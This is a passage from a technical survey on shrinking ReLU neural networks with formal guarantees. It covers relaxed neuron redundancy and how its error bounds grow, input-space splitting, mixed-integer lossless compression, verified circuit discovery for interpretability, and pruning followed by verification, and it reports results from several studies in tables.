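Result-preserving redundancy, a weaker condition for classifiers, allows the scores to change as long as the winning label stays the same for every input. In an example from the paper, a network gives two labels the scores 1.3 and 0.3. Removing one neuron changes the scores to 1.0 and 0.6, but the first label still wins.

Neurons may each be result-preserving when deleted alone but not when deleted together. Suppose a label leads by 1.5 and two neurons each contribute 1 to that lead. Deleting either one leaves a lead of 0.5, but deleting both changes the label. The verifier therefore has to check the whole set of deletions in a final query. A developer who needs the scores, for example to average them in an ensemble, can't rely on this kind of redundancy.

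The fourth kind, relaxed redundancy, allows a small error. A straight line takes the place of the ReLU, and the developer chooses how far the two may differ. Suppose a verifier has shown that a ReLU's input x always lies between −1 and 3. Replacing the ReLU with zero could cause an error of 3, and replacing it with x itself could cause an error of 1. The best line is

0.75x + 0.375

This line is off by 0.375 in three places. At x = −1 it gives −0.375 instead of 0, at x = 0 it gives 0.375 instead of 0, and at x = 3 it gives 2.625 instead of 3. The error is smaller everywhere else.

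No other line has a smaller maximum error. For a line ax + b, the errors at those three points are at least a − b, b and 3 − 3a − b. If these bounds are averaged with weights 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8, a and b cancel out and the result is 0.375, so at least one of the errors must be 0.375 or more.

For an input between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, the best line has slope u/(u − l). Its constant term and its maximum error are both −l·u / (2(u − l)). The error is small when the neuron is almost always on or almost always off. For example, if the input lies between −0.01 and 3, the maximum error is about 0.005.

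### How small errors grow

Lahav and Katz prove that the errors of relaxed neurons add up rather than multiply when a developer replaces one neuron after another. If the input to a neuron is off by up to 0.2 and its replacement line adds an error of 0.1, the output is off by at most 0.3. The errors don't multiply because the ReLU and its best line both have slopes between 0 and 1, so neither can enlarge an incoming error.

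The weights between layers, however, can enlarge an error. An error of 0.375 that passes through a weight of −2 can shift the next neuron's sum by 0.75. If another neuron contributes an error of 0.1 through a weight of 1, the sum can be off by 0.85. The bound has to cover the case where all the errors push the sum in the same direction for the same input. If a neuron has 50 incoming weights of size 0.2 and every incoming value is off by the same amount, its sum can be off by ten times that amount. Over five such layers, the error could grow by a factor of 100,000.

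The results for the 45 aircraft networks show this growth. Each row of the table adds to the removals in the rows above it, and the last three rows use increasingly large tolerances for a single neuron.

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Proved bound on the output error |
|---|---|---|
| Always off | 4.0% | 0 |
| Also always on | 4.2% | 0 |
| Also relaxed, tolerance 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
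| Also relaxed, tolerance 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| Also relaxed, tolerance 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

Each of the last two steps removes only about one more neuron per network but makes the bound more than 100 times larger. The newly removed neurons can each be off by up to ten times as much as before, and the weights of several later layers multiply any errors in the early layers. The outputs may change by much less than 525, because Lahav and Katz write that their bounds are far from tight, and errors in different directions will often cancel.

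Still, a developer can rely only on the proved bound. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a rule for applying such a bound to labels. If every score changes by at most τ, the gap between two scores changes by at most 2τ, so the smaller network keeps the original's label wherever the original's best score leads by more than 2τ. With the three bounds in the table, the necessary lead is 0.04, 5.28 or about 1,050. The last of these is probably useless, and accepting it would let the developer remove two or three more neurons per network.

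### Splitting the input space

Few neurons are redundant across all possible encounters between two aircraft, but many more are redundant within a group of similar encounters. Lahav and Katz therefore divide the input space into parts, make a copy of the network for each part, and remove the neurons that are redundant there. At run time, the system finds the part that contains the current input and runs only that part's network.

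The toy network shows why this helps. Halving its input square along each axis gives four smaller squares. In the two where both inputs have the same sign, the network reduces to a single linear formula. In the other two, x₁ + x₂ can still be positive or negative, so both ReLUs have to stay.

For one of the aircraft networks, Lahav and Katz cut the range of each of the five inputs into eight equal pieces, which splits the input space into 8⁵ = 32,768 parts. They began with mixed-integer programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear formula when some variables must be whole numbers. Solving two such problems per neuron gives a lower and an upper bound on its input. Each problem had a limit of ten seconds, but a solver that runs out of time still returns a valid, looser bound. On average across the parts, this step alone proved 67.3% of the neurons phase-redundant.

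The remaining steps were too slow to run on every part, so the study applied them to 50 parts chosen at random. The bounds proved 68.5% of the neurons in this sample redundant. This is close to the average for all the parts, which suggests that the sample was representative. Running 100,000 random inputs ruled out phase redundancy for another 26.4%. The verifier had four hours per query for the remaining 5.1% and proved a further 1.7% redundant. The bounds, which took the least computation, therefore found nearly all the phase-redundant neurons. *Fairify* (2022), a tool for checking whether networks are fair, also computes quick bounds first and sends only the undecided neurons to a solver.

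The procedure removed an average of 82.5% of the neurons in the sampled parts, while another 7.2% stayed because the verifier timed out. Phase-redundant neurons, whose removal leaves the outputs unchanged, account for 70.2 percentage points of the 82.5%. The other 12.3 points are result-preserving neurons, whose removal can change the scores but not the label. The 4.2% figure for the whole input space counts only phase-redundant neurons, so it should be compared with 70.2% rather than 82.5%.

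The paper's introduction gives another number, a reduction of "up to 71%" with outputs that match within a set tolerance. The evaluation doesn't explain this number. The closest figure is the 70.2%, which also fits the introduction's reference to outputs rather than labels. If the 71% comes from that result, it is an average, not a maximum.

The result-preserving figure is also less certain. The procedure first found neurons that could be removed one at a time, then used random inputs to choose a set that seemed removable together, and finally used the verifier to check the whole set. This check succeeded in only 75% of the sampled parts. The procedure removed every hidden neuron in some parts, leaving a linear formula, but only 58% in another.

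Splitting makes the system faster but takes much more memory. One of the original networks has 13,305 weights and constants. In the best case, all 32,768 parts would collapse into linear formulas of 30 numbers each, or 983,040 numbers in total. That is about 74 times as many as before, for just one of the 45 networks. In return, each decision would take 25 multiplications instead of 13,000. Lahav and Katz recommend splitting where speed is crucial and storage is plentiful, so it is not well suited to a small drone.

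The method also depends on having few inputs. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and halving each pixel's range once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, about 10²³⁶. Lahav and Katz suggest splitting the values of a small hidden layer instead, but haven't tested this.

Newer verifiers could reduce the time needed to check so many parts. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that saves facts it has proved about a region, such as "neurons 3 and 8 are never on together". Any such fact is also true in every part of the region, so the verifier doesn't have to prove it again after a split. On 491 queries that needed splitting, all from a spacecraft-docking problem, this reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Likewise, a neuron that is always off in a region is always off in both halves, so a program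 that splits step by step would need to recheck only the neurons still in use. The paper does not test the method on pruning.

### Exact compression by mixed-integer programming

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) reached much the same idea from the field of optimization. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, they call two networks locally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a stated domain. For images, the domain contains every possible combination of pixel values, including those that look like noise. Their algorithm, LEO, shrinks a network while keeping it locally equivalent to the original.

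LEO describes each ReLU to the solver with a variable z that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If g is the neuron's input and h its output, the constraints are

- g = h − k
- 0 ≤ h ≤ H·z
- 0 ≤ k ≤ K·(1 − z)

Here H and K are constant upper bounds on h and k. When z = 1, the last line forces k to be 0, so h = g. When z = 0, the second line forces h to be 0, so g = −k, which can't be positive. These constraints therefore describe a ReLU exactly. The solver then looks for the largest and smallest possible g. If the largest is negative, the neuron is always off, and if the smallest is positive, it is always on.

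Serra and colleagues tested LEO on handwritten digits. They trained 31 networks for each combination of size and training setting, and varied the strength of an ℓ1 penalty. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so it pushes weights towards zero during training. The table gives averages for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed, of 200 | Neurons always on |
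|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 | 29.1 |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 | 93.4 |

Without the penalty, LEO found nothing to remove in any of the networks. The penalty helps because it leaves many neurons with weights far smaller than their constant term, so the constant determines whether the neuron is on. If a neuron's constant is −0.5 and its positive weights add up to 0.3, no image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can turn it on. A mild penalty gave a smaller network and slightly better accuracy, so a developer who plans to compress a network this way should consider the penalty before training it.

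All the neurons that LEO removed were always off. It can also remove an always-on neuron, but only if the neuron's weights are a combination of those of other always-on neurons in the same layer. That never happened in these experiments, so LEO removed none of the always-on neurons, which made up almost half the neurons in the networks with the strongest penalty.

LEO solves separate problems for every neuron, which takes about seven minutes for a network of 200 neurons. In the 2021 paper, Serra and colleagues replaced these with a single search. The program keeps one list of neurons that have not yet turned on for any input and another of neurons that have not yet turned off. It first runs the training images through the network to shorten both lists, then uses the solver to find inputs that remove more neurons from the lists. Once the solver proves that no such input exists, every neuron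 left in either list is redundant. On networks for small colour photographs, the median run was 183 times faster than with the older method.

This speed allowed the method to compress networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. For networks that recognise digits, it removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections with no loss of accuracy compared with training without the penalty. The share of connections is higher because a connection disappears when the neuron at either end is removed, so keeping 80% of the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers keeps only 64% of the connections between them. For the colour photographs, the method removed up to 56% of the connections.

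The same paper has the best evidence that proofs may be unnecessary for ordinary use. Serra and colleagues skipped the solver and treated every neuron that never switched between on and off across the training images as redundant. This took seconds and marked 32% of the neurons in the digit networks and about 41% in those for colour photographs. Only about 1% of the marked neurons switched on the test images. A developer who cares only about images like these would lose very little by using this shortcut. The proof also covers all other inputs, including images altered to turn on a neuron that is normally off.

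### Larger networks and smaller regions

Mixed-integer programming is too slow for very large networks. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) handles larger networks by considering only the ε-ball around a single image and using fast bounds instead of an exact solver. The bounds miss some redundant neurons but never mark a necessary one as redundant.

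They also have a better way to handle always-on neurons. Each neuron in the next layer uses only a weighted total of these neurons' values, so if that layer has ten neurons, ten totals can replace any number of always-on neurons, with no connections that skip a layer. A ReLU would turn a negative total into zero, so the method adds a constant to keep the total from going negative and subtracts that constant in the next layer. For example, if both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the total x₁ − x₂ + 1 can be as low as −1, so adding 1 is enough.

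The method starts at the last hidden layer, because the output layer after it is usually small, and works backwards. In the digit networks that LEO compressed with the strongest penalty, the method could have replaced the 58 always-on neurons in the second layer with ten.

Across 12 image networks, Zhong and colleagues reduced the number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average. The largest network went from 286,820 ReLUs to about 7,200 in 3.5 seconds. Each reduced network matches the original only inside one ε-ball, so it can't replace the original in general use, but it makes robustness queries easier to answer. The α,β-CROWN verifier ran about 1.5 times faster on average with the reduced networks and answered 11 more queries within its time limit. The gain was smaller than the reduction in size might suggest, perhaps because the verifier never needed to split neurons that were always on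 or always off.

Other methods give up exact equivalence but keep a guarantee. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) merges neurons with similar values throughout a region of inputs and tracks the largest possible error. If the verifier then proves that the reduced network is safe with that error included, the original is safe too.

Removing redundant neurons can also loosen a bound. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer et al. (2026) dropped always-on neurons from a robustness calculation based on semidefinite programming, which gives tight bounds but is slow. This more than halved the computing time for one version of the calculation. The bounds were weaker, though less so for networks with many always-on or always-off neurons.

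Much of the recent work treats neurons that are almost redundant as if they were redundant. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, simplify networks that model chemical processes in design problems. They adjust the constants of neurons that are nearly always on or off so that these never switch, merge neurons that tend to switch together, and compensate for the resulting error. On a problem that combined three such networks, this reduced the solving time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions were within 1% of the original ones. An engineer can check a proposed design against the full model afterwards, so a proof matters less here than it would for a network used in an aircraft.

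Dobler and Lemmerich examined 61 classifiers for different tasks and found no neurons that they could prove were always on. But their test only checked whether a neuron's weights, constant and inputs were all non-negative. A verifier, which also takes the range of the inputs into account, might have found some. Dobler and Lemmerich then removed neurons that were on for most of the sample data, until each network was down to a quarter of its original size. Most of the classifiers were as accurate as before, and the paper calls this compression "lossless". But the word refers only to measured accuracy, and some of the other classifiers lost up to 50 percentage points.

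## Extracting a small subnetwork proved to match the whole

People also shrink networks to understand them. In circuit discovery, researchers look for the few components of a network that produce one particular behaviour. They call those components a circuit, and hope that a person can understand it when the full network is far too large to follow.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. One test case is the language model GPT-2 Small, which completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from a prompt that doesn't call for this behaviour, then measures how much the model's predictions change on average over a set of sample prompts. If the change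 is below a threshold, ACDC drops the connection. In this test case, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections.

Patching means replacing the value of a removed component. Some researchers patch with values from another input, as ACDC does, and others use zero or the component's average value.

An average over samples can hide inputs on which the circuit and the full network differ, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) argues for also judging circuits by their worst inputs, but searching samples can still miss bad inputs that lie between them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to decide which components can be removed from a circuit.

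### A neuron that only looks removable

The toy network from the first section computes y = −a − b, where a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0). Suppose the samples are (0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). In each sample, x₁ + x₂ is positive, so b is zero. Fixing b at zero changes none of the three outputs, so a search based on these samples would remove b.

If each input can vary by up to ε = 0.3 and the circuit's output must stay within δ = 0.2 of the full network's, b has to stay. The region around (0.2, 0.1) then includes (−0.1, −0.2), where the full network outputs −0.3 and the circuit without b outputs 0, a gap of 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the sum of the inputs never falls below 0.1 around any of the three samples, so b can be removed.

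Hadad and colleagues call the first of their three guarantees input robustness. It requires that, for every input in the ε-balls around the samples,

|circuit's output − full network's output| ≤ δ

with the removed components fixed at a constant such as zero. The query stacks the full network and the candidate circuit side by side and gives both the same input, much like the earlier queries about two networks. Q describes a gap larger than δ, so UNSAT proves that the circuit passes.

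The second guarantee, patching robustness, keeps the input fixed at a sample and lets the removed components take any combination of values that some input in a chosen region would give them. Around (0.2, 0.1) with ε = 0.3, b can be anything from 0 to 0.3. The circuit's output at (0.2, 0.1) can therefore be as low as −0.6, while the correct output is −0.3, so removing b fails this test too.

This query also contains two copies, but with separate inputs. The full network receives the varying input and passes the values of the removed components to the circuit, which receives the fixed sample. The verifier compares the circuit's output with the full network's output at that sample. A version with three copies checks input and patching robustness together.

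If the patching region is small, a component can seem unnecessary only because its value barely changes there. If the region shrinks to the sample itself, every removed component keeps its normal value, and even an empty circuit passes.

### Four kinds of minimality

The third guarantee is minimality, which can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

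- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ and v₅ are each 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1
- v₆ = 0

The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The two equal pairs cancel out, so the output always equals x₂. A circuit passes if it gives that output for all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is impossible to remove on its own | All six |
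| Locally minimal | No single component is removable | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components is removable | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ isn't subset-minimal because v₂ and v₃ can go together, although neither can go alone. (The paper gives v₁ to v₅ as an example that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal as well.)

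### Searching for a minimal circuit

The main algorithm is a greedy search like ACDC's, with a proof in place of the sample test:

1. Start with the full network and list its components from the output back to the input.
2. Ask the verifier whether the circuit still passes without the next component.
3. Remove the component if the verifier proves that it does, and otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every component has had one test.

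A single pass may leave a component that became removable only after others were removed later in the pass. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. For a network with 34 components, one pass takes 34 tests and the repeated version takes at most 595.

A binary search needs only about six tests. It removes the first half of the list, then tries removing more if the circuit passes and less if it fails. It stops when removing the next component on the list would break the circuit, which guarantees only quasi-minimality.

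The greedy search finds a subset-minimal circuit in one pass if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller one that passes, and let c be a component that only the larger circuit has. When the search tested removing c, the remaining components included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity, the test would have passed and the search would have removed c.

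*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that adding connections to a circuit can move its output on a given input further from the full model's, so monotonicity isn't guaranteed. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test is monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and combining some components' values from one input with the remaining components' values from another must always give values that a single input in the patching region could produce.

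The toy network can break the second condition, for example with the samples (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), ε = 0.05 for both regions, and δ = 0.5. The full network outputs roughly −1 throughout both regions. If the circuit keeps neither neuron, a and b both take their values from the same other input, so the output is still about −1 and the circuit passes. If it keeps only a, a can be 1 because of the first sample while b is 1 because of the second, so the output is about −2 and the circuit fails. The greedy search can't remove either neuron alone, so it keeps both and never finds the empty circuit.

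The condition will rarely hold exactly in a network with several layers, because the values in one layer determine those in the next. Hadad and colleagues don't report checking it for the networks they tested, so the circuits in their experiments may not be subset-minimal.

Their last algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that passes the test. It uses blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal makes the network fail. If the test is monotonic, every passing circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the smallest set that includes a member of each is {1, 3}, so a passing circuit needs at least two components. The algorithm collects blocking sets of one component, then two, and so on, and each time computes the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set found so far. If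 that set passes the test, it is a smallest possible circuit. Otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit.

### Three images per circuit

Hadad and colleagues tested the greedy search on four image networks. Three are classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, outputs a number used to steer a taxiing aircraft. The components are neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. A filter is a small set of weights that the network slides across an image to detect a pattern.

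They built at least 100 circuits per network, each from three images. For the three classifiers, the images in each set belonged to the same class. The α,β-CROWN verifier had a limit of 45 seconds per query. The sampling baseline used the same greedy search but checked each removal only on the three images. Both methods set removed components to zero.

| Network | Components | ε | Size, sampling | Sampling circuits that held up | Size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
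|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits matched the whole network, because the search removed a component only after proving that the circuit would still match without it. On average, they had about 0.7 to 3.3 more components than the baseline's circuits. The baseline took less than a third of a second per circuit.

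However, the baseline is weak. It uses only three images, and trying random changes or a gradient attack around each one would probably have caught many of the bad removals with little compute. The experiments don't include this stronger baseline, so they show that three samples are not enough, but not that a proof is necessary.

The results also depend on what counts as a match. For the classifiers, the test compared only the score of the correct label, with a tolerance of 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. A circuit can pass this test and still choose another label, because the other scores can change. On the digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried a test that requires the correct label to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the sampling circuits passed. The proved circuits were more than twice as large, averaging 12.0 neurons compared with 5.2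 for the sampling circuits.

Larger regions need larger circuits. With the original test on digits, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the proved circuits from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, which simplifies the network very little. None of the sampling circuits passed the test at ε = 0.05.

For patching robustness, the baselines replaced removed components with zero or with their average over 100 training images.

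| Network | Zero: size, held up | Average: size, held up | Proved: size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 |

The percentages exclude circuits for which the final check timed out, including 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases. The proved digit circuits are smaller than the baseline ones, probably because values from nearby images disturb the network less than zeros do. When the patching region for digits was reduced from ε = 0.01 to 0.005, the proved circuits shrank to 11.3 neurons. The CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 91% of the filters, so they explain little.

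The minimality experiment used single digit images and required both input and patching robustness. Searching for blocking sets of up to three neurons took thousands of queries per image, split across 14 processes. The greedy search sometimes reached the lower bound, but the paper plots these results without giving a frequency.

### An explanation, not a replacement

A compressed network has to do the original's job, while a circuit only has to show which components matter for one behaviour on a few inputs. The digit circuits, for instance, are proved to match one score to within 2 points around three images, and another three images may give a different circuit. Nobody would deploy a circuit in place of the original network, which has to stay available for comparison.

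The experiments measure the circuits' size and robustness, but not whether people understand them. Hadad and colleagues offer only an informal illustration, using one traffic sign for which the proved circuit had 26 filters and the sampling circuit had 35. The proved circuit's heatmaps, which show the image areas that influenced its answer, were closer to the full network's than the sampling circuit's were, and they barely moved when the image changed slightly.

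A proof also can't correct a poor choice of test. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked how often the usual score ranked higher the one that reproduced the model's answers less well. For GPT-2-style date completion, with candidates made by editing a known circuit, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when they patched with values from other prompts and in 53.4% when they patched with zeros. The input-robustness experiments above patched with zeros.

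The main limitation Hadad and colleagues state is that verifiers can't yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this problem for language models by checking one layer at a time. They prove a bound on how much a layer can differ from a more readable replacement, over a region that includes swapping words for synonyms.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to find exact circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. For choosing the right closing bracket, one circuit was correct on all 256 development prompts but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The search reached a perfect score on new prompts only with a circuit that used all 144 of the model's attention heads (the parts that move information between words). For closing quotation marks, Somani replaced an attention head with a short program and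 adjusted its output. The resulting circuit had three connections, and a solver proved it correct on 1,280 listed prompts, though the proof applies only to the rebuilt model and not to the original.

Even a circuit with a proof may depend on which examples the researcher happened to start from. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a discovery algorithm many times on random subsets of the examples. They keep a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than τ, and otherwise leave it undecided. If each run deletes every example with probability p, the decided components stay the same after up to

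r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

additions, deletions or swaps of examples, at a chosen statistical confidence. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The method works with models too large for a verifier, including GPT-2 Small, but it guarantees only that the choice of components is stable, and a stable circuit can still behave differently from the full network.

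## Pruning first and verifying afterwards

Removing only the parts that are provably redundant usually leaves most of a network in place. A developer can instead prune by rules of thumb, retrain the network to recover its accuracy, and run the verifier only on the result. This can remove three-quarters of the neurons or more than 90% of the weights, and a smaller network is usually easier to verify. But the pruned network computes a different function from the original, so the developer has to prove every property again.

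### Cutting the smallest weights and retraining

In weight pruning, the developer sorts the weights by absolute value and sets the smallest ones to zero. If a neuron computes 0.9x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.4x₃, the −0.05 is set to zero first. Training then continues with the remaining weights, which adjust to compensate. Developers often repeat this in rounds, because one large cut tends to do more damage. In *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues (2026) remove a quarter of the remaining weights in each round, so about 1% are left after 16 rounds.

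Neuron pruning deletes neurons along with their connections. Lastrucci and colleagues rank neurons by the total size of their incoming weights. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) use a scale factor γ that each neuron acquires during training. They train with an ℓ1 penalty on these factors, λ·Σ|γ|, then delete the neurons with the smallest factors and retrain.

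Weight pruning sometimes removes neurons as a side effect. A neuron that has lost all its incoming weights outputs a constant, which the developer can fold into the next layer before deleting the neuron.

### Why a pruned network is easier to verify

Cutting a network from 112 neurons to 27 lowers the largest possible number of on/off combinations from about 5 × 10³³ to 134 million.

Pruning also narrows the ranges that a verifier pushes through the network. Suppose a neuron's sum is x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1.1, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −0.1 and 2.3, so the ReLU could be on or off. If pruning removes the 0.2 weight, the sum lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so the ReLU is always on and the verifier doesn't need to split it into two cases.

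Lastrucci and colleagues prove that setting weights to zero never widens any of these ranges, as long as the other weights stay the same. Retraining changes the other weights, so the guarantee no longer holds, though in their experiments the average range still shrank as pruning increased. Narrowing a range can also make the sign uncertain. If z lies between 2 and 3 and x between −0.5 and 0.5, z + x is always positive. Deleting the connection from z halves the width of the range but leaves only x, which can be positive or negative.

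The same paper has the largest measurement of how much time pruning saves. The task is to find the input that gives a trained network its lowest output, using the same mixed-integer description of each ReLU as some verifiers. This is closely related to verification, which checks whether the output can fall below a given value. Across more than 1,000 networks, pruning made the search between 10 and 10,000 times faster. Unpruned networks with about 200,000 parameters reached the two-hour limit, but removing 80% of the neurons or 99% of the weights made them solvable. When training included a penalty designed to zero out whole neurons, removing 60% of the neurons was enough.

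These networks had only two inputs, so the speed-ups may not carry over to images. The loss of accuracy depended on the network's shape. It was greatest in small networks with many narrow layers, where the average error was up to 70 percentage points higher when 99% of the weights were pruned, probably because pruning a narrow layer can remove a whole path from input to output. Pruning and retraining also take time, so Lastrucci and colleagues found that mild pruning, or none, was often better for a single search. A developer who plans thousands of queries can justify pruning much more.

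### An early test on digits and clothing

In 2020, Guidotti and colleagues pruned small networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing, then tried to verify them with three tools. These were Marabou, MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, and ERAN, which computes fast bounds before calling a similar solver. Each query had a ten-minute time limit and used ε = 0.1. The table gives the results for the smaller of the two networks trained on digits. The "attack" column shows accuracy under a quick gradient attack, and the last three columns give the number of queries solved.

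| Version | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Attack | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 32.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 34.6% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Half of neurons removed | 55 | 27,804 | 97.5% | 20.4% | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| 75% of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 17.0% | 18 | 16 | 20 |

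The verifiers solved none of the 59 queries on the original network and 54 on the smallest pruned version, which was about three percentage points less accurate. On clothing images, the same amount of neuron pruning raised the number of solved queries from 1 to all 59, while accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.4%.

Removing neurons helped verification more than removing weights did. The weight-pruned digit network had little more than half as many weights as the smallest neuron-pruned one, yet the verifiers solved only half as many queries on it. Guidotti and colleagues explain that an exact solver needs variables and constraints for every ReLU, and deleting weights leaves most of the ReLUs in place. But when they ran ERAN with fast bounds alone, the weight-pruned digit network took less time per query, 0.23 seconds compared with 0.40 for the neuron-pruned one.

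A solved query can end in SAT as well as UNSAT, so these gains don't mean that the networks became more robust. The smallest digit network withstood the attack on only about half as many images as the original network. In most cases, neuron pruning left this number about the same or raised it for the clothing networks.

The penalty may also account for much of the improvement. One digit network was trained with the strongest penalty but had no neurons deleted. On that network, Marabou solved none of the 20 queries, but MIPVerify solved 15 and ERAN solved all 20, almost as many as they solved after deletion. MIPVerify and ERAN can drop a neuron themselves once its weights are zero.

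The larger digit network, which had 224 hidden neurons, needed heavy pruning before the verifiers could solve most of the queries. The three verifiers together solved one of 59 queries with half of those neurons removed, and 51 with 80% removed.

On some heavily pruned networks in the experiments, Marabou stopped at once and reported UNSAT, which a careless user could have mistaken for a proof, and MIPVerify returned values that weren't numbers. Guidotti and colleagues suspected that matrices full of zeros had caused numerical problems, and they counted these queries as unsolved.

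### Whether pruning raises certified robustness

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, found that it can. They pruned a seven-layer image network in 16 rounds by several methods, resetting the surviving weights to their starting values before each retraining. They then ran the Beta-CROWN verifier on 200 images, with five minutes for each. They trained some networks on attacked images (adversarial training) and others to improve a guaranteed bound directly (certified training). The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

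| Training | Version | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Full | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | 3% of weights left | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |
| Adversarial | 35% of filters left | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% |
| Certified | Full | 54.1% | – | 43.0% |
| Certified | 13% of weights left | 61.0% | – | 50.1% |

With adversarial training, pruning raised certified accuracy by more than 20 points but may have lowered robust accuracy. Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so it is roughly between 1.5% and 68.6% for the full network and between 23.5% and 55.4% for the one with 3% of its weights. Verification took an average of 279 seconds per image on the full network, so the 1.5% mostly reflects timeouts. Pruning made the network easier to verify but reduced ordinary accuracy by 20 points. Li and colleagues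 attribute this trade-off to the ReLUs, because a network whose ReLUs never switch is easy to verify but is only a linear function.

The results for certified training are better evidence of a real gain. Verification took less than seven seconds per image on average, so few images could have timed out, and ordinary accuracy rose too. The comparison still favours pruning somewhat, because Li and colleagues verified the network from every round and reported the best one. At ε = 8/255, plain weight pruning raised certified accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8%. One version that also penalised undecided ReLUs lowered it to 28.0%, while Li and colleagues' own version of that penalty raised it to 31.5%.

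A related method makes some neurons linear instead of removing them. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) finds ReLUs that are undecided on many images and matter little to the output. It replaces each one with a line ax + b, then retrains a and b along with the other weights. Unlike the relaxed removal of neurons with a proved error, this method gives no bound on how much the new network's outputs can differ from the old one's. The table compares it with a method that sets the least important neurons to zero. Both changed half of the neurons, and α,β-CROWN checked 1,000 images per network.

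| Network | Version | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.1 | Original | 99.3% | 97.1% | 0.1% |
| | Set to zero | 99.2% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| | Replaced by lines | 98.7% | 92.7% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, ε = 2/255 | Original | 80.0% | 62.2% | 37.4% |
| | Set to zero | 79.1% | 61.8% | 42.5% |
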